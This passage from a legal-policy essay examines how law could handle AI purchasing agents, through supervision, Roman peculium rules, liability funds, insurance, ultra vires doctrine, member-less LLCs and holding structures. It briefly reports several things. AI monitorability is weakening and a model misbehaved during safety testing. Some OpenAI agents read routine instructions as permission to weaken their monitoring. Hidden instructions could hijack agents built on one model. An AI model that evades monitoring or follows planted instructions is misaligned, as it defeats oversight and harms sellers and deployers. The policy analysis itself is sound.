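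The chain could send only the riskiest 2% of orders to a person. That is 100 a day, or five hours' work at three minutes each. The other 4,900 would go out without review, including any large purchase that the AI agent has split into smaller orders.

Random checks can uncover a recurring fault, but they seldom stop a particular bad order. If 0.3% of orders are bad, the AI agent places about fifteen bad ones a day. A random daily sample of 100 contains at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. A reviewer would need about four days on average to find the first, and by then the AI agent would have placed nearly sixty.

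At this scale, a supervisor's more useful powers are setting limits that the payment system enforces and suspending the AI agent without having to give reasons first. A statute could require both powers. It could also make the agent's authority lapse unless the supervisor renews it, say every week, after looking at a summary of its purchases. The Irish courts' yearly review has the same purpose, but an AI agent making 5,000 purchases a day would make about 1.8 million between reviews.

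### Software as the supervisor

Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI because people are too slow. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes how a monitor can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. The monitor is often a language model that reads the AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. For the chain of shops, the monitor could read all 5,000 orders and pass the doubtful ones to a manager.

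How well supervision works depends on whether the supervisor can catch the AI agent misbehaving, and that is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. They drew on the institute's tests of models before release, and they also mention that an AI system had recently misbehaved during the institute's testing.

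Those results matter more for some checks on trade than for others. An order leaves records with the seller and the bank, which the AI agent cannot easily alter, so a monitor can compare them with the limit without understanding the AI agent's reasoning. It is much harder to tell why the AI agent chose one seller over a cheaper one, and a monitor that relies on the AI agent's written reasoning to find out may become less useful with each new model.

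Installing a monitor should therefore not be enough to satisfy a deployer's duty to supervise. The statute could require the deployer to test the monitor, for instance by planting twenty bad orders a month among the real ones and recording how many it catches. If it catches only nine after an update, down from eighteen, the spending limit should fall until the monitor improves. A developer should not supply both the AI agent and the only monitor, because the same flaw or commercial interest could affect both.

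### When supervision ends

Guardianship is supposed to help an adult reach the point where she no longer needs it. The Irish Act requires everyone who intervenes in an adult's affairs to restrict her as little as possible and to help her take part in the decisions. If the court finds on review that she can make her own decisions again, it must discharge or change its order.

For software, the argument for light supervision rests mostly on cost. Checking the office-supplies agent's orders for ten years does not wrong it, so a drafter can drop the presumption in favour of less restriction and ask only whether a check prevents more loss than it costs. If a manager spends $5 of time on an order and the chance of losing $6,000 is one in a thousand, the check saves an expected $6 at most and is barely worth making. If a better model cut the chance to one in ten thousand, the check would lose $4.40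 an order. The calculation has to be redone when the developer replaces the model. If AI systems came to have interests of their own, an owner who profits from the agent's work would be a poor choice as its guardian.

The supervisor, too, may disappear. The Hawaii bill would let a court name a successor guardian in advance, who takes over when a specified event occurs. A register of AI agents could also require a named successor, which would be a professional or public body. If the office-supplies firm dissolved, the successor would suspend the AI agent, cancel orders that no seller had yet accepted, deal with the remaining claims and then close the agent's entry in the register. Under the bill, a guardian who resigns or loses the post remains liable for what he did and must account for the ward's money. If the same rule applied to deployers, a firm could not escape the laptop debt by handing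 its AI agent to a new supervisor the day before the invoice fell due.

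## Providing a fund for the agent's debts

Suspending an AI agent and closing its register entry does not get the seller paid, and the agent's duty to pay does not help them if the agent has no money. Roman sellers had a similar problem with slaves, who ran shops, ships and estates for their masters but could own nothing themselves.

### What a Roman seller could claim

Early Roman law let a master benefit from a slave's bargains without being liable for them. Sellers became reluctant to deal with slaves, as Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, gradually gave sellers six claims against the master.

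A master who had ordered a deal owed the whole debt. Gaius explains in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century AD, that the seller had relied on the master's credit, not the slave's. By the same reasoning, a master who put a slave in charge of a ship or shop was liable for everything the slave borrowed or bought for it.

The master could limit such an appointment, but sellers had to be able to see the limit. The jurist Ulpian wanted a notice in plain letters in front of the shop, in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain destroyed the notice, or the slave took it down to deceive a customer, the master was liable anyway. On that reasoning, a firm would be bound if its AI agent left the $5,000 cap out of its messages to sellers.

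If the master had neither ordered the deal nor made an appointment that covered it, he owed the amount by which the deal had enriched him. He owed the rest only up to the value of the peculium, the fund he had set aside for the slave to manage. In an example from Gaius, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to his master's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the lender the first 5,000 in full because it paid his debt, and he owes the other 5,000 only up to the value of the fund.

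The judge valued the fund after deducting whatever the slave owed the master. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost this priority and had to share the trading stock and its profits with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.

For theft and other wrongs, the master could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim.

### The laptop order under the Roman rules

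If the firm appointed the AI agent to buy office supplies up to $5,000 an order, and sellers could see the limit, the $40,000 order would fall outside the appointment. The Digest, a sixth-century collection of jurists' writings (Scott, 1932), contains a similar case. A master allowed his slave to pay eight gold coins for another slave, but the slave paid ten. The master could reclaim the extra two, and the seller could then recover them only from the buying slave's fund.

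If the firm approves the order, it owes $40,000. If it never approves the order but its staff use the laptops, it owes for its enrichment. The jurists charged a master the full price of goods he needed and the true value of goods he did not. So if the firm did not need the laptops and their true value is the $34,000 the seller could have resold them for, the firm owes $34,000 and the $10,000 fund covers the remaining $6,000. If the firm returns the laptops, it has gained nothing, and the fund pays the $6,000 the seller loses on resale.

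| What happened | Firm pays | Fund pays | Seller still loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm approved the order | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Staff used the laptops without the firm's approval | $34,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| The firm returned the laptops | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| The firm returned them, but the AI agent "owed" it $8,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| A thief tricked the AI agent into sending them elsewhere | $0 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

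The fourth row shows why a drafter should not copy the master's deduction. The firm keeps the books, so it could record the cost of every earlier mistake as the AI agent's debt and empty the fund on paper. If the firm and the seller had to share the fund in proportion to their claims, as a master who knew of the trading had to do with other creditors, the firm would claim $8,000 and the seller would recover about $4,300 of its $6,000. Ranking the firm last would give the seller the full $6,000.

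The jurists also gave priority to whichever creditor won a judgment first. If three sellers were each owed $6,000 and the fund held $10,000, the first to win a judgment would collect the full $6,000, the second $4,000 and the third nothing. Equal shares of $3,333 would at least remove the reason to race to court.

A master could also take the fund back. The judge valued the fund at the time of judgment and added back only what the master had removed maliciously, so the seller had to prove malice. A modern statute would do better to bar the owner from withdrawing the money.

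Surrendering the wrongdoer made sense when the wrongdoer was valuable, and Gaius thought it unjust that a master should lose more than the slave. But a company that hands over one instance of an AI agent loses nothing, because it can start another. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have discharged its liability for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by giving the government a copy of the software. A more useful Roman rule is that liability for a wrong followed the slave to a new owner. Liability for an AI agent's wrongs could likewise follow its register entry when a firm sells the agent.

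### The digital peculium

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, proposed a version of the fund for software in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. The owner of unregistered software would stay strictly liable for everything it did. An owner who registered it would be liable only up to the amount in a ring-fenced fund, backed by an insurer or similar institution. The cap would not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

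Katz saw that a Roman seller could not tell how large the fund was or how many other creditors had a claim on it. His register would therefore show the owner, the size of the fund and the claims that might still arise. Each order would reserve part of the fund until the time limit for claims had passed or both sides reported that they were satisfied.

If the office-supplies agent places 2,600 orders a year and each reserves $500 for thirty days, about 214 reservations are open at once and tie up $107,000, more than ten times the fund. If sellers release the reservations within a working day, the day's ten orders tie up only $5,000. The fund is therefore practical for goods that a buyer can check on arrival, but much less practical for anything with a long warranty.

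The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has developed the idea furthest. In *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011), Pagallo compares robots with Roman slaves because both can create obligations for someone else, but adds that this does not mean treating robots as modern slaves. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Pagallo lists a modern peculium, along with registers and insurance policies, as a way to make AI systems accountable in business without making them persons. Izumo takes up the proposal in *Digital Specific Property of Robots* for a similar reason, because Izumo considers the electronic personhood that the European Parliament suggested in 2017 to be premature.

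Chopra and White use Rome more narrowly, to argue that software can bind its user without being a legal person, as slaves could bind their masters. They are less sure where an artificial person's assets would come from, but suggest that it could earn them by working. An agent that earned a 1% fee on $1 million of purchases a year would fill the $10,000 fund in a year, though the firm would in effect be paying for it either way.

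### Objections to borrowing from slavery

The moral objection to the Roman precedent is that slaves were people. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso 2018) describes how Roman law treated them sometimes as objects and sometimes as real individuals. Its commercial rules made it profitable to own them, and a drafter who cites those rules as a precedent presents part of Roman slavery as a success. Chesterman would rather strengthen ordinary liability and require financial security for possible harm, neither of which needs the Roman precedent.

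The history also gives less support than the analogy suggests. Slaves had a personal reason to protect the fund, since they commonly bought their freedom with it. Today's office-supplies agent has no comparable reason to be careful with its $10,000. Pagallo warns that experts in robotics generally present Roman law as simpler than it was, and Heine and Quintavalla deny that Roman law offers a blueprint. They point out that scholars who concentrate on the peculium neglect the claims that made masters liable in full.

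That neglect matters because the default rule has changed. In Rome the fund improved the seller's position, since a master had originally owed nothing. Under American law today, a firm is generally liable for whatever its software orders, so adding a fund and a cap would take rights away from sellers. The Roman rule for appointed managers, full liability within a visible limit, better suits an AI agent that a firm has put in charge of its purchasing.

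A drafter who still wants the fund does not have to model it on slavery. Free sons and daughters under their father's power could also have a peculium, and the Digest discusses one son who was a magistrate. Modern law has ways of setting money aside for people who may be harmed, and these are easier to defend.

### Capital, insurance and compensation funds

The simplest way to provide a fund is to require a minimum capital. A German limited company needs €25,000 in capital when its founders set it up, and Delaware's draft law on artificial intelligence companies has its own capital rule. But a company may spend its capital on running the business, so the money may be gone when a creditor needs it. A fixed sum also doesn't change with how much the AI agent buys.

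The $10,000 fund could easily be too small. If one order in a thousand causes a $6,000 loss, 2,600 orders a year produce an expected loss of $15,600. The fund would cover the first seller's loss in full and $4,000 of the second's, and then it would be empty. A statute would need to suspend the AI agent's power to place orders until the firm had refilled the fund.

The total premium for compulsory insurance rises with the number of orders. In this example an insurer would charge about $6 an order plus its costs, and it could charge less if the firm set a daily limit or tested its monitor. Katz would have the owner deposit the full amount at first, then replace part of the deposit with an insurance policy as the insurer learned how the software behaved. Enforcement could follow the model of car insurance in the European Union, where an injured person can claim directly from the driver's insurer.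 However, requiring insurance would in effect ban any kind of AI agent that no insurer will cover.

Insurance does not help if nobody bought a policy. EU countries have bodies that compensate victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. A similar fund, financed by a small levy on registered agents, could pay people harmed by an orphaned or escaped AI agent. Careful firms would then be paying for careless ones, so the fund should pay only when no owner, insurer or developer can.

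International law on oil spills combines these methods. The shipowner must insure its liability up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. A fund financed by oil importers covers losses above that limit, also up to a maximum. For AI agents, the deployer could insure against ordinary losses, and developers could pay into a fund for larger ones.

### Product liability without a fund

A fund matters less if the law can hold someone with money liable. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The EU revised these rules in Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs older products.

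Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product. If a developer's model is a defective component of another company's product, the victim can claim from either company. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume that the product is defective. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

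The directive would not help the laptop seller, which is a company with a financial loss. Only human beings can claim, and only for harm such as death, injury, or damage to private property and data. A family could claim if a defective AI agent that ran their heating set fire to the house, but they would still need a defendant able to pay. If every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes but does not require them to.

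For debts under contracts, a drafter therefore still has to choose between the deployer's full liability and a cap with a fund behind it.

### Splitting one business into twenty

A cap on liability also changes how the owner behaves before anything goes wrong. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a November paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. The paper treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability, the rule that owners lose at most what they put in, and examines when the people responsible would still take enough care. The first concern it raises is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

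Suppose an owner runs AI agents that together have a 1% chance each year of causing a single loss of $1,000,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the owner puts the business in one entity with $50,000, the entity's expected payment is 1% of $50,000, or $500 a year. If the owner instead splits the business evenly into twenty entities with $2,500 each, the total chance of the loss is still 1%, but only the entity that causes it has to pay, and it has only $2,500. The twenty entities' combined expected payment is therefore $25 a year.

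The owner's money still totals $50,000, and each entity would satisfy a law that required $2,500, but the amount the owner gains by being careful has changed. Suppose a yearly safety check would halve the chance of the loss.

| Arrangement | Expected payment without the check | Most the owner would spend on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| One entity with $50,000 | $500 | $250 |
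| Twenty entities with $2,500 each | $25 | $12.50 |

A check that costs $200 prevents $5,000 of expected harm. An owner with one entity would have barely enough reason to buy it, and an owner with twenty would not buy it.

Zucca would add up liability across all the entities under common control. The victim could then collect the full $50,000 from all twenty, which would bring the expected payment back to $500 and again give the owner a reason to buy the $200 check. The owner would still take too little care, because $50,000 is only 5% of the loss. If a check cost $1,000 and was worth $5,000 to the public, the owner would still refuse it. Adding up liability solves the problem of splitting, but insurance or the owner's own assets would have to cover the rest of the loss.

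Owners of ordinary companies have tried the same thing. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a taxi owner who had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The judges said that if the companies were really parts of one business, an injured pedestrian might reach the assets of the whole group, but that this alone would not make the owner personally liable. The taxi owner had to pay fees and do paperwork to form his ten companies, whereas software could fill in the forms for ten thousand AI entities in an afternoon.

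How well the rule works depends on how it defines control, because an owner could put each entity in the name of a different friend. A drafter should therefore look at who instructs the AI agents, who funds them and who receives the profits, and treat entities that share any of these as one unless their owners prove otherwise.

### One defect in every agent

Insurance works by pooling risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $1,000,000 loss, and the losses are independent. The insurer expects about ten losses a year, or $10 million in claims, and a premium of about $10,000 a firm covers that expected cost. More than nineteen losses would occur in fewer than one year in two hundred, so with $19 million the insurer can meet its claims almost every year.

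Now suppose all thousand firms use AI agents built on the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a defect in the model affects all of them at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but there are no claims in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $1 billion in claims in the remaining year. An insurer with $19 million would then pay less than two cents on the dollar. Adding another thousand firms with the same model would double the claims without spreading the risk.

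Such shared defects are plausible because a fraudster who finds a hidden instruction, like those in Microsoft's simulated market, that works on one firm's AI agent can use it against every other firm whose agent runs on the same model.

Capital rules may not account for the risk of a shared defect. EU insurance regulation is meant to ensure that insurers hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the chance of the shared defect is 0.4% a year, it falls within the 0.5% of years that the rule does not cover. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year but would not change the required capital. Zucca concludes that regulators should also judge a capital rule by the care it encourages.

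The deployers cannot repair the model, so the developer's incentive matters most. If each of the thousand firms has $50,000 and the defect causes harm, together they pay $50 million and leave $950 million of the harm uncompensated. Zucca argues that the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules, and compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who cannot price their investments.

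Regulators usually require the lender in a securitisation to keep at least 5% of the risk. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the defect, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $2 million a year on testing. Testing would reduce its expected losses by $4.75 million a year if it had to bear all of the unpaid $950 million, but by only about $240,000 if it had to bear 5%. It would therefore pay for the testing in the first case but not the second.

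Zucca therefore wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models, and to hold capital to pay for it. A developer would have to cover nearly all of what deployers cannot pay. If nobody outside the company can observe its safety work, the developer would have to pay for the full harm, because no regulator or insurer could reward that work directly.

The remedy requires courts to distinguish defects in the model from a deployer's bad instructions, which they could do by comparing deployers. If firms with different instructions all had the same error on the same day, the cause is probably the model. An error at only one firm suggests a problem with that firm's settings. Deployers should remain liable for their share up to what they can pay, or they would have little reason to set spending limits.

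Developers would pass the cost on to their customers. In the example, a developer that carried the whole risk would charge each firm about $10,000 more a year, which is the yearly cost of the risk whoever bears it. A developer that gives its model away has no customers to charge. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but lets victims claim from a company that builds such software into its own product. That company may have only $50,000, so victims of a defect in a free model would bear any harm beyond that unless a compensation fund covered it.

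## Limiting the agent to a purpose through company law

A firm can already get much of what a partial status offers by forming a company. The company has a registered name and its own money, its owners can lose only what they put in, and its founders can limit it to one purpose. For about a century, English courts treated contracts outside such limits as void.

### Contracts beyond a company's objects

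The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company listed its purposes, known as its objects, in a public document called the memorandum. They were to make and sell railway carriages and equipment, and to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors then bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contract was void because building a railway was not among the objects. The judges read "general contractors" as covering only work connected with mechanical engineering. Even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make the contract valid, because the company never had the capacity to make it.

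*From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986) explains that the ultra vires rule was meant to protect investors and creditors by stopping directors from spending the company's assets on unauthorised ventures. Judges softened the rule by treating a company as having whatever powers it needed to pursue its objects.

Outsiders bore the losses. Anyone could read a company's memorandum at the public registry, so the courts treated everyone as having read it. In 1953 an English judge rejected a fuel merchant's claim against a company that had registered as a maker of gowns but had since moved into veneered panels. The merchant had supplied coke in response to a letter whose letterhead described the company as a panel maker. He had never looked up the company's objects, but the judge held that he should have known they did not include panels.

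Companies responded by drafting long, broad objects clauses, as *Objects Clause and Section 3A of the Companies Act 1985* describes. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), which Casemine summarises, a rubber company's memorandum listed its objects under thirty heads. The judges accepted the memorandum because the registrar had already accepted it. In 1966 the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that allowed a company to enter any business its directors thought would go well with its existing ones. By then the rule gave investors little protection, but it could still harm a supplier who dealt with a company whose clause was narrow.

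### The modern rules

Under section 39 of the *Companies Act 2006*, nobody can challenge a British company's act on the ground that its constitution did not allow it. Section 40 protects a seller who deals with the company in good faith from limits on what the directors may do or authorise. The seller does not have to look up the limits, and knowing that the directors exceeded them is not by itself bad faith. Inside the company, however, a shareholder can ask a court to stop a forbidden deal before the company is committed to it, and directors who ignore the limits may have to compensate the company.

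The American rule is similar. More than half the states base their corporation laws largely on the *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016). Section 3.04 of the Act leaves three ways to challenge an act beyond the company's powers: a shareholder can sue to stop it, the company can sue the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can intervene. According to the official comment, a court will generally stop a deal only if the outsider was specifically aware that it exceeded the company's powers. The Vermont General Assembly's *Ultra vires* section reproduces the Act's rule almost word for word.

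British charities are an exception. A charity that is a company can escape a contract outside its constitution if the other side knew it was a charity and either knew that the constitution forbade the deal or did not pay full value. Whoever alleges that the other side knew must prove it. A drafter could use the same rule for AI agents and define knowledge narrowly, so that a purpose limit binds a seller only if the deployer proves that the seller's system received the limit before accepting the order.

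### Six hundred void contracts

The old rule survived almost unchanged for public bodies. Between 1987 and 1989 the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into nearly 600 derivatives transactions, according to *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018). Many were interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends. Suppose a council agrees to receive a fixed 10% on £10 million and to pay the market rate. The council gains £200,000 a year if the market rate falls to 8% and loses £400,000 a year if it rises to 14%.

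British interest rates doubled between May 1988 and October 1989, and the council's swaps began to lose large sums. The district auditor went to court, and in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (1991) the House of Lords held that the swaps were outside a council's functions and that the contracts were void.

The banks had assumed that councils were safe customers acting within their powers. The ruling caused them "grave concern", as the House of Lords acknowledged in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). There, a German bank had paid Islington council £2.5 million at the start of a swap, and the council paid back about £1.35 million before it stopped. The bank recovered the remaining £1.15 million, but only with simple interest.

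Banks could also reclaim their losses on swaps that had run their full course. A judge upheld such a claim in 1993, according to a 1998 judgment on BAILII, a free database of British cases. So a party that had simply lost money on a swap got it back years later, because the other side had never had the power to enter into the contract.

English councils now have broader powers, and Waller and Dorling discuss a recent swap by Plymouth City Council in *Interest rate swaps*. But the problem of contracts outside a public body's powers has come up again with bodies from Norway, the Netherlands and Italy. An AI agent could cause the same problem quickly. At ten orders a working day, the office-supplies agent would make 600 contracts in twelve weeks, and if a court later found that a class of them lay outside its purpose, every seller affected would have to unwind those sales.

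### The laptop order under both rules

Suppose the firm forms a supply company whose only purpose is to buy office supplies. The company has $10,000, and the AI agent places its orders.

Under the old rule, a court would first ask whether laptops are office supplies. If not, the contract is void. The supply company returns the laptops, and the seller loses $6,000 on resale and has no claim on the $10,000. The firm could not approve the order even if it wanted the laptops. The seller could also refuse to deliver, for instance if the market price had risen. An order for $40,000 of paper would fall within the company's purpose, which limits the kind of goods but not the amount.

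Under the modern rule, the supply company cannot rely on its purpose clause against the seller. It can still argue that it never authorised the software to place such an order, because the official comment to section 3.04 leaves that question to agency law. If the seller reasonably believed that the company had authorised the order, the company owes $40,000 but has only $10,000. The table shows the seller's loss in that case.

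| Who ordered, and under which rule | The laptops come back | A thief diverted the laptops |
|---|---|---|
| The supply company, old rule | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| The supply company, modern rule | $0 | $30,000 |
| The firm in its own name | $0 | $0, if the firm is solvent |

So the modern rule helps the seller, but the separate company can cost it far more than the purpose clause ever would.

An American seller that knew about the purpose clause is in a weaker position. Suppose it paid $37,000 for the laptops, has not yet shipped them, and can sell them elsewhere for only $34,000. If the firm, as shareholder, persuades a court to stop the sale, the court can compensate the seller for its $3,000 loss on the laptops but not for the $3,000 profit it expected.

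### Software that refuses

The old ultra vires rule, which limited a company to its stated purposes, failed partly because suppliers seldom checked the registry that recorded those purposes and because directors could ignore them. Both problems are smaller for an AI agent, since sellers' systems can read its limits and the firm's payment system can block orders outside them. Breaches would then be rare, and an outsider harmed by one would have had fair warning.

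This works for limits that a program can check from the order itself, such as a price cap or a list of forty approved sellers. Limits on the type of goods are harder to apply, and they also depend on the seller's product description. A shop that wants the sale can list a laptop as a "desk accessory".

A limit on what the goods are for is harder still, because their purpose may not be clear from the order. Forty laptops are office equipment if the staff use them and trading stock if the firm resells them. English judges faced the same difficulty with loans. A company set up to provide services to foreign visitors turned to breeding pigs. In 1969 the Court of Appeal held that its bank could not enforce a loan because the bank knew the money was for the pigs, though the same loan for a tourist office would have been valid.

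Vague purposes also cause disputes between careful people. Riche's case depended on the meaning of the words "general contractors". In the High Court of Australia's *H. A. Stephenson & Son Limited v Gillanders, Arbuthnot and Company* (1931), the judges had to decide whether a produce merchant's company had the power to speculate in jute goods. An AI agent told to "keep the office equipped" has to make this kind of judgement many times a day. It may also be wrong in its own favour, as the OpenAI agents were when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

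The firm could use a second AI model to judge whether each order fits the purpose. Suppose 26 of the 2,600 orders a year do not, and the second model stops 90% of those but also 2% of the proper ones. It would stop about 23 bad orders and 51 good ones. Someone would have to review those 74 orders, and a legal rule would still be needed for who pays for the roughly three bad orders that go through. A purpose limit also doesn't prevent orders that are individually proper but excessive in total, such as the candle orders at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop.

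A drafter should therefore bind outsiders with limits they can check, and leave the general purpose as an internal duty of the people who run the company. The 2006 Act takes a similar approach.

### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in a 2016 article in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* that existing American law already lets software control a company with no human owner. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, can set most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder forms an LLC as its only member, writes into the agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, puts money into the company and then resigns. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern reads the uniform model for those laws as allowing the agreement to override that rule. The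 program would then control a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2017) and found it alarming. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to imprison helps most. They could hide that software ran them, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. They could also move to another jurisdiction whenever one tightened its rules. Since states and countries compete for company registrations, LoPucki doubted any single government could stop them.

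Brensing thinks that newer laws requiring companies to disclose their owners have partly met these concerns. They have done less in the United States than this suggests, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from reporting their owners under the federal disclosure law.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's premise, arguing that courts would not read the LLC statutes as allowing an LLC without members. His prediction seems the better one, because legislators assumed that an LLC has members when they wrote those statutes, and a judge facing an unpaid seller would have little reason to adopt a clever reading that leaves nobody in charge.

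The laptop seller would have a claim on the same $10,000 whatever a court decided, because a member of an LLC does not owe the LLC's debts. But if the firm did not stay on as a member, the seller would lose someone who could replace the software, refill the fund or decide to honour the order.

Ordinary corporations are harder to put under an AI agent's control, because American law requires their directors to be natural persons. Other kinds of firms may have managers that are legal persons but not natural persons. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, therefore proposes making sufficiently advanced AI systems legal persons and allowing them to manage only private firms that are not corporations, subject to registration, capital requirements and rules for removing them. Bayern's method, by contrast, was meant to make such personhood unnecessary.

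### Companies run by blockchain code

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), holders of digital tokens vote, and programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, carry out the results. In 2021 Wyoming's legislature allowed DAOs to register as LLCs, which protects their members from personal liability. A DAO could have an algorithm manage it only if someone could update its code, and it would dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. Both rules would suit a company run by an AI agent, because they keep the company correctable and close it if it is abandoned.

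The Ooki DAO shows what can happen without registration. Its founders had run a trading platform through an ordinary LLC. In 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, and one of them told supporters that this would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued the DAO in 2022 and delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge in California treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under the commodities statute, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. The founders had already settled for $250,000 with the Commission, which treated them as personally liable because they were members of the association.

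Since nobody contested the case, it is weak authority. It still suggests that when software operates without a legal form, courts are likely to look for the people who took part in running it. For a seller, this may be better than dealing with a shell company. If the supply company were an unregistered association, the seller could try to collect the full $40,000 from the firm as a participant.

Argentina's government wants to go further than Wyoming. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could run, with or without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous form would need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). On that wording, the promoter would probably not be liable for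 laptops the company ordered a year later. President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the plan a leap into the void. As of September, the bill had not become law.

### A holding company above the AI agent

Brensing's structure of holding and operating companies keeps people in control and can use existing European company law. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which owns assets and makes contracts. A holding company owns the operating company and serves as its director, and it can veto decisions and shut the system down. A natural person controls the holding company. Brensing prefers Cyprus or Malta because their laws allow a company to be a director of another company.

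The operating company's articles would bind it to a purpose. It would spend half its net profits on research, legal work and advocacy about AI governance, including possible recognition of AI systems. It could not make weapons, violate human rights or do anything that contradicts the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It would publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year. If there were a crime, a security breach or a systematic departure from the purpose, the AI system would be suspended immediately and the holding company would take over.

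Some of these limits, such as the ban on weapons and the share of profits, are easy to apply. The one on development goals is as vague as a Victorian objects clause. The seventeen goals include economic growth and action on climate change, and an operating company that sold cheap flights would arguably serve the first and work against the second. The clause would not give outsiders much warning either. Under EU company law, acts outside a limited company's objects still bind it, although member states may make an exception where the other side knew or must have known that the act was outside them.

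The more serious objection is that the structure shifts responsibility without assigning it to anyone. Brensing answers that a victim would at least have one obvious defendant, and that courts can disregard a company that its owners use to escape their obligations. The second answer is weak because Cypriot company law largely follows English law, and since 2013 English judges have reserved this remedy for cases where someone uses a company to evade a duty they already had. The remedy would not apply to a firm that set up the structure before buying anything.

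Brensing also describes the holding company as bearing ultimate liability, but a company does not become liable for a limited company's debts just by owning it. If the supply company were the operating company, the seller could collect $10,000 from it but, without a written guarantee, nothing from the holding company. A drafter who likes this model should require a guarantee and record it in the register. Even then, the seller could collect only as much as the holding company owned, because it too is a limited company and the person behind it would not owe the debt.

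The structure is also untested. Brensing's paper describes a pilot in Cyprus as under development, but a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects, covers only six months of preparation, during which no company would be formed. It budgets $2,500 for lawyers to examine whether the structure is feasible. Brensing, a behavioural biologist, says in the request that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that safety researchers find its shutdown arrangements inadequate. That objection would be reasonable, because the paper counts the legal and reputational consequences of an arbitrary shutdown as a benefit, and those consequences would also make a manager hesitate when a shutdown was urgent.

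### The question the shell leaves open

In all these structures the company is the legal person and the AI agent remains a thing the company uses. For most purposes this avoids the question of the agent's own status. The seller knows whom to sue, and courts already know how to handle a company's debts and insolvency. The algorithmic corporation works the same way, except that its designers say openly that AI agents will run it.

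The question returns whenever a legal rule depends on what the company knew or intended. Suppose the AI agent gets thirty days' credit by telling the seller that the supply company has $200,000 in the bank, and its logs show that it had just read a balance of $10,000. Fraud requires someone to make a false statement knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, and the only human involved, the person behind the holding company, never saw the message. The seller could sue for breach of contract but might fail to prove fraud, and in many legal systems proof of fraud would let it pursue whoever was behind the lie. If a court imputed the AI agent's knowledge to the company, as agency law does with a human agent's, it would give the software a role that the law has so far reserved for people, without any legislator having decided that it should.

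## Judging a real bill: Delaware's artificial intelligence company

A draft Delaware bill would let a firm form an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, managed by an AI agent working without routine human supervision. At first, these companies could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state exempts selected firms from some of its rules and monitors the results. The bill covers most of the choices involved in designing a partial legal status, but some of its provisions conflict with each other.

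### How the draft came about

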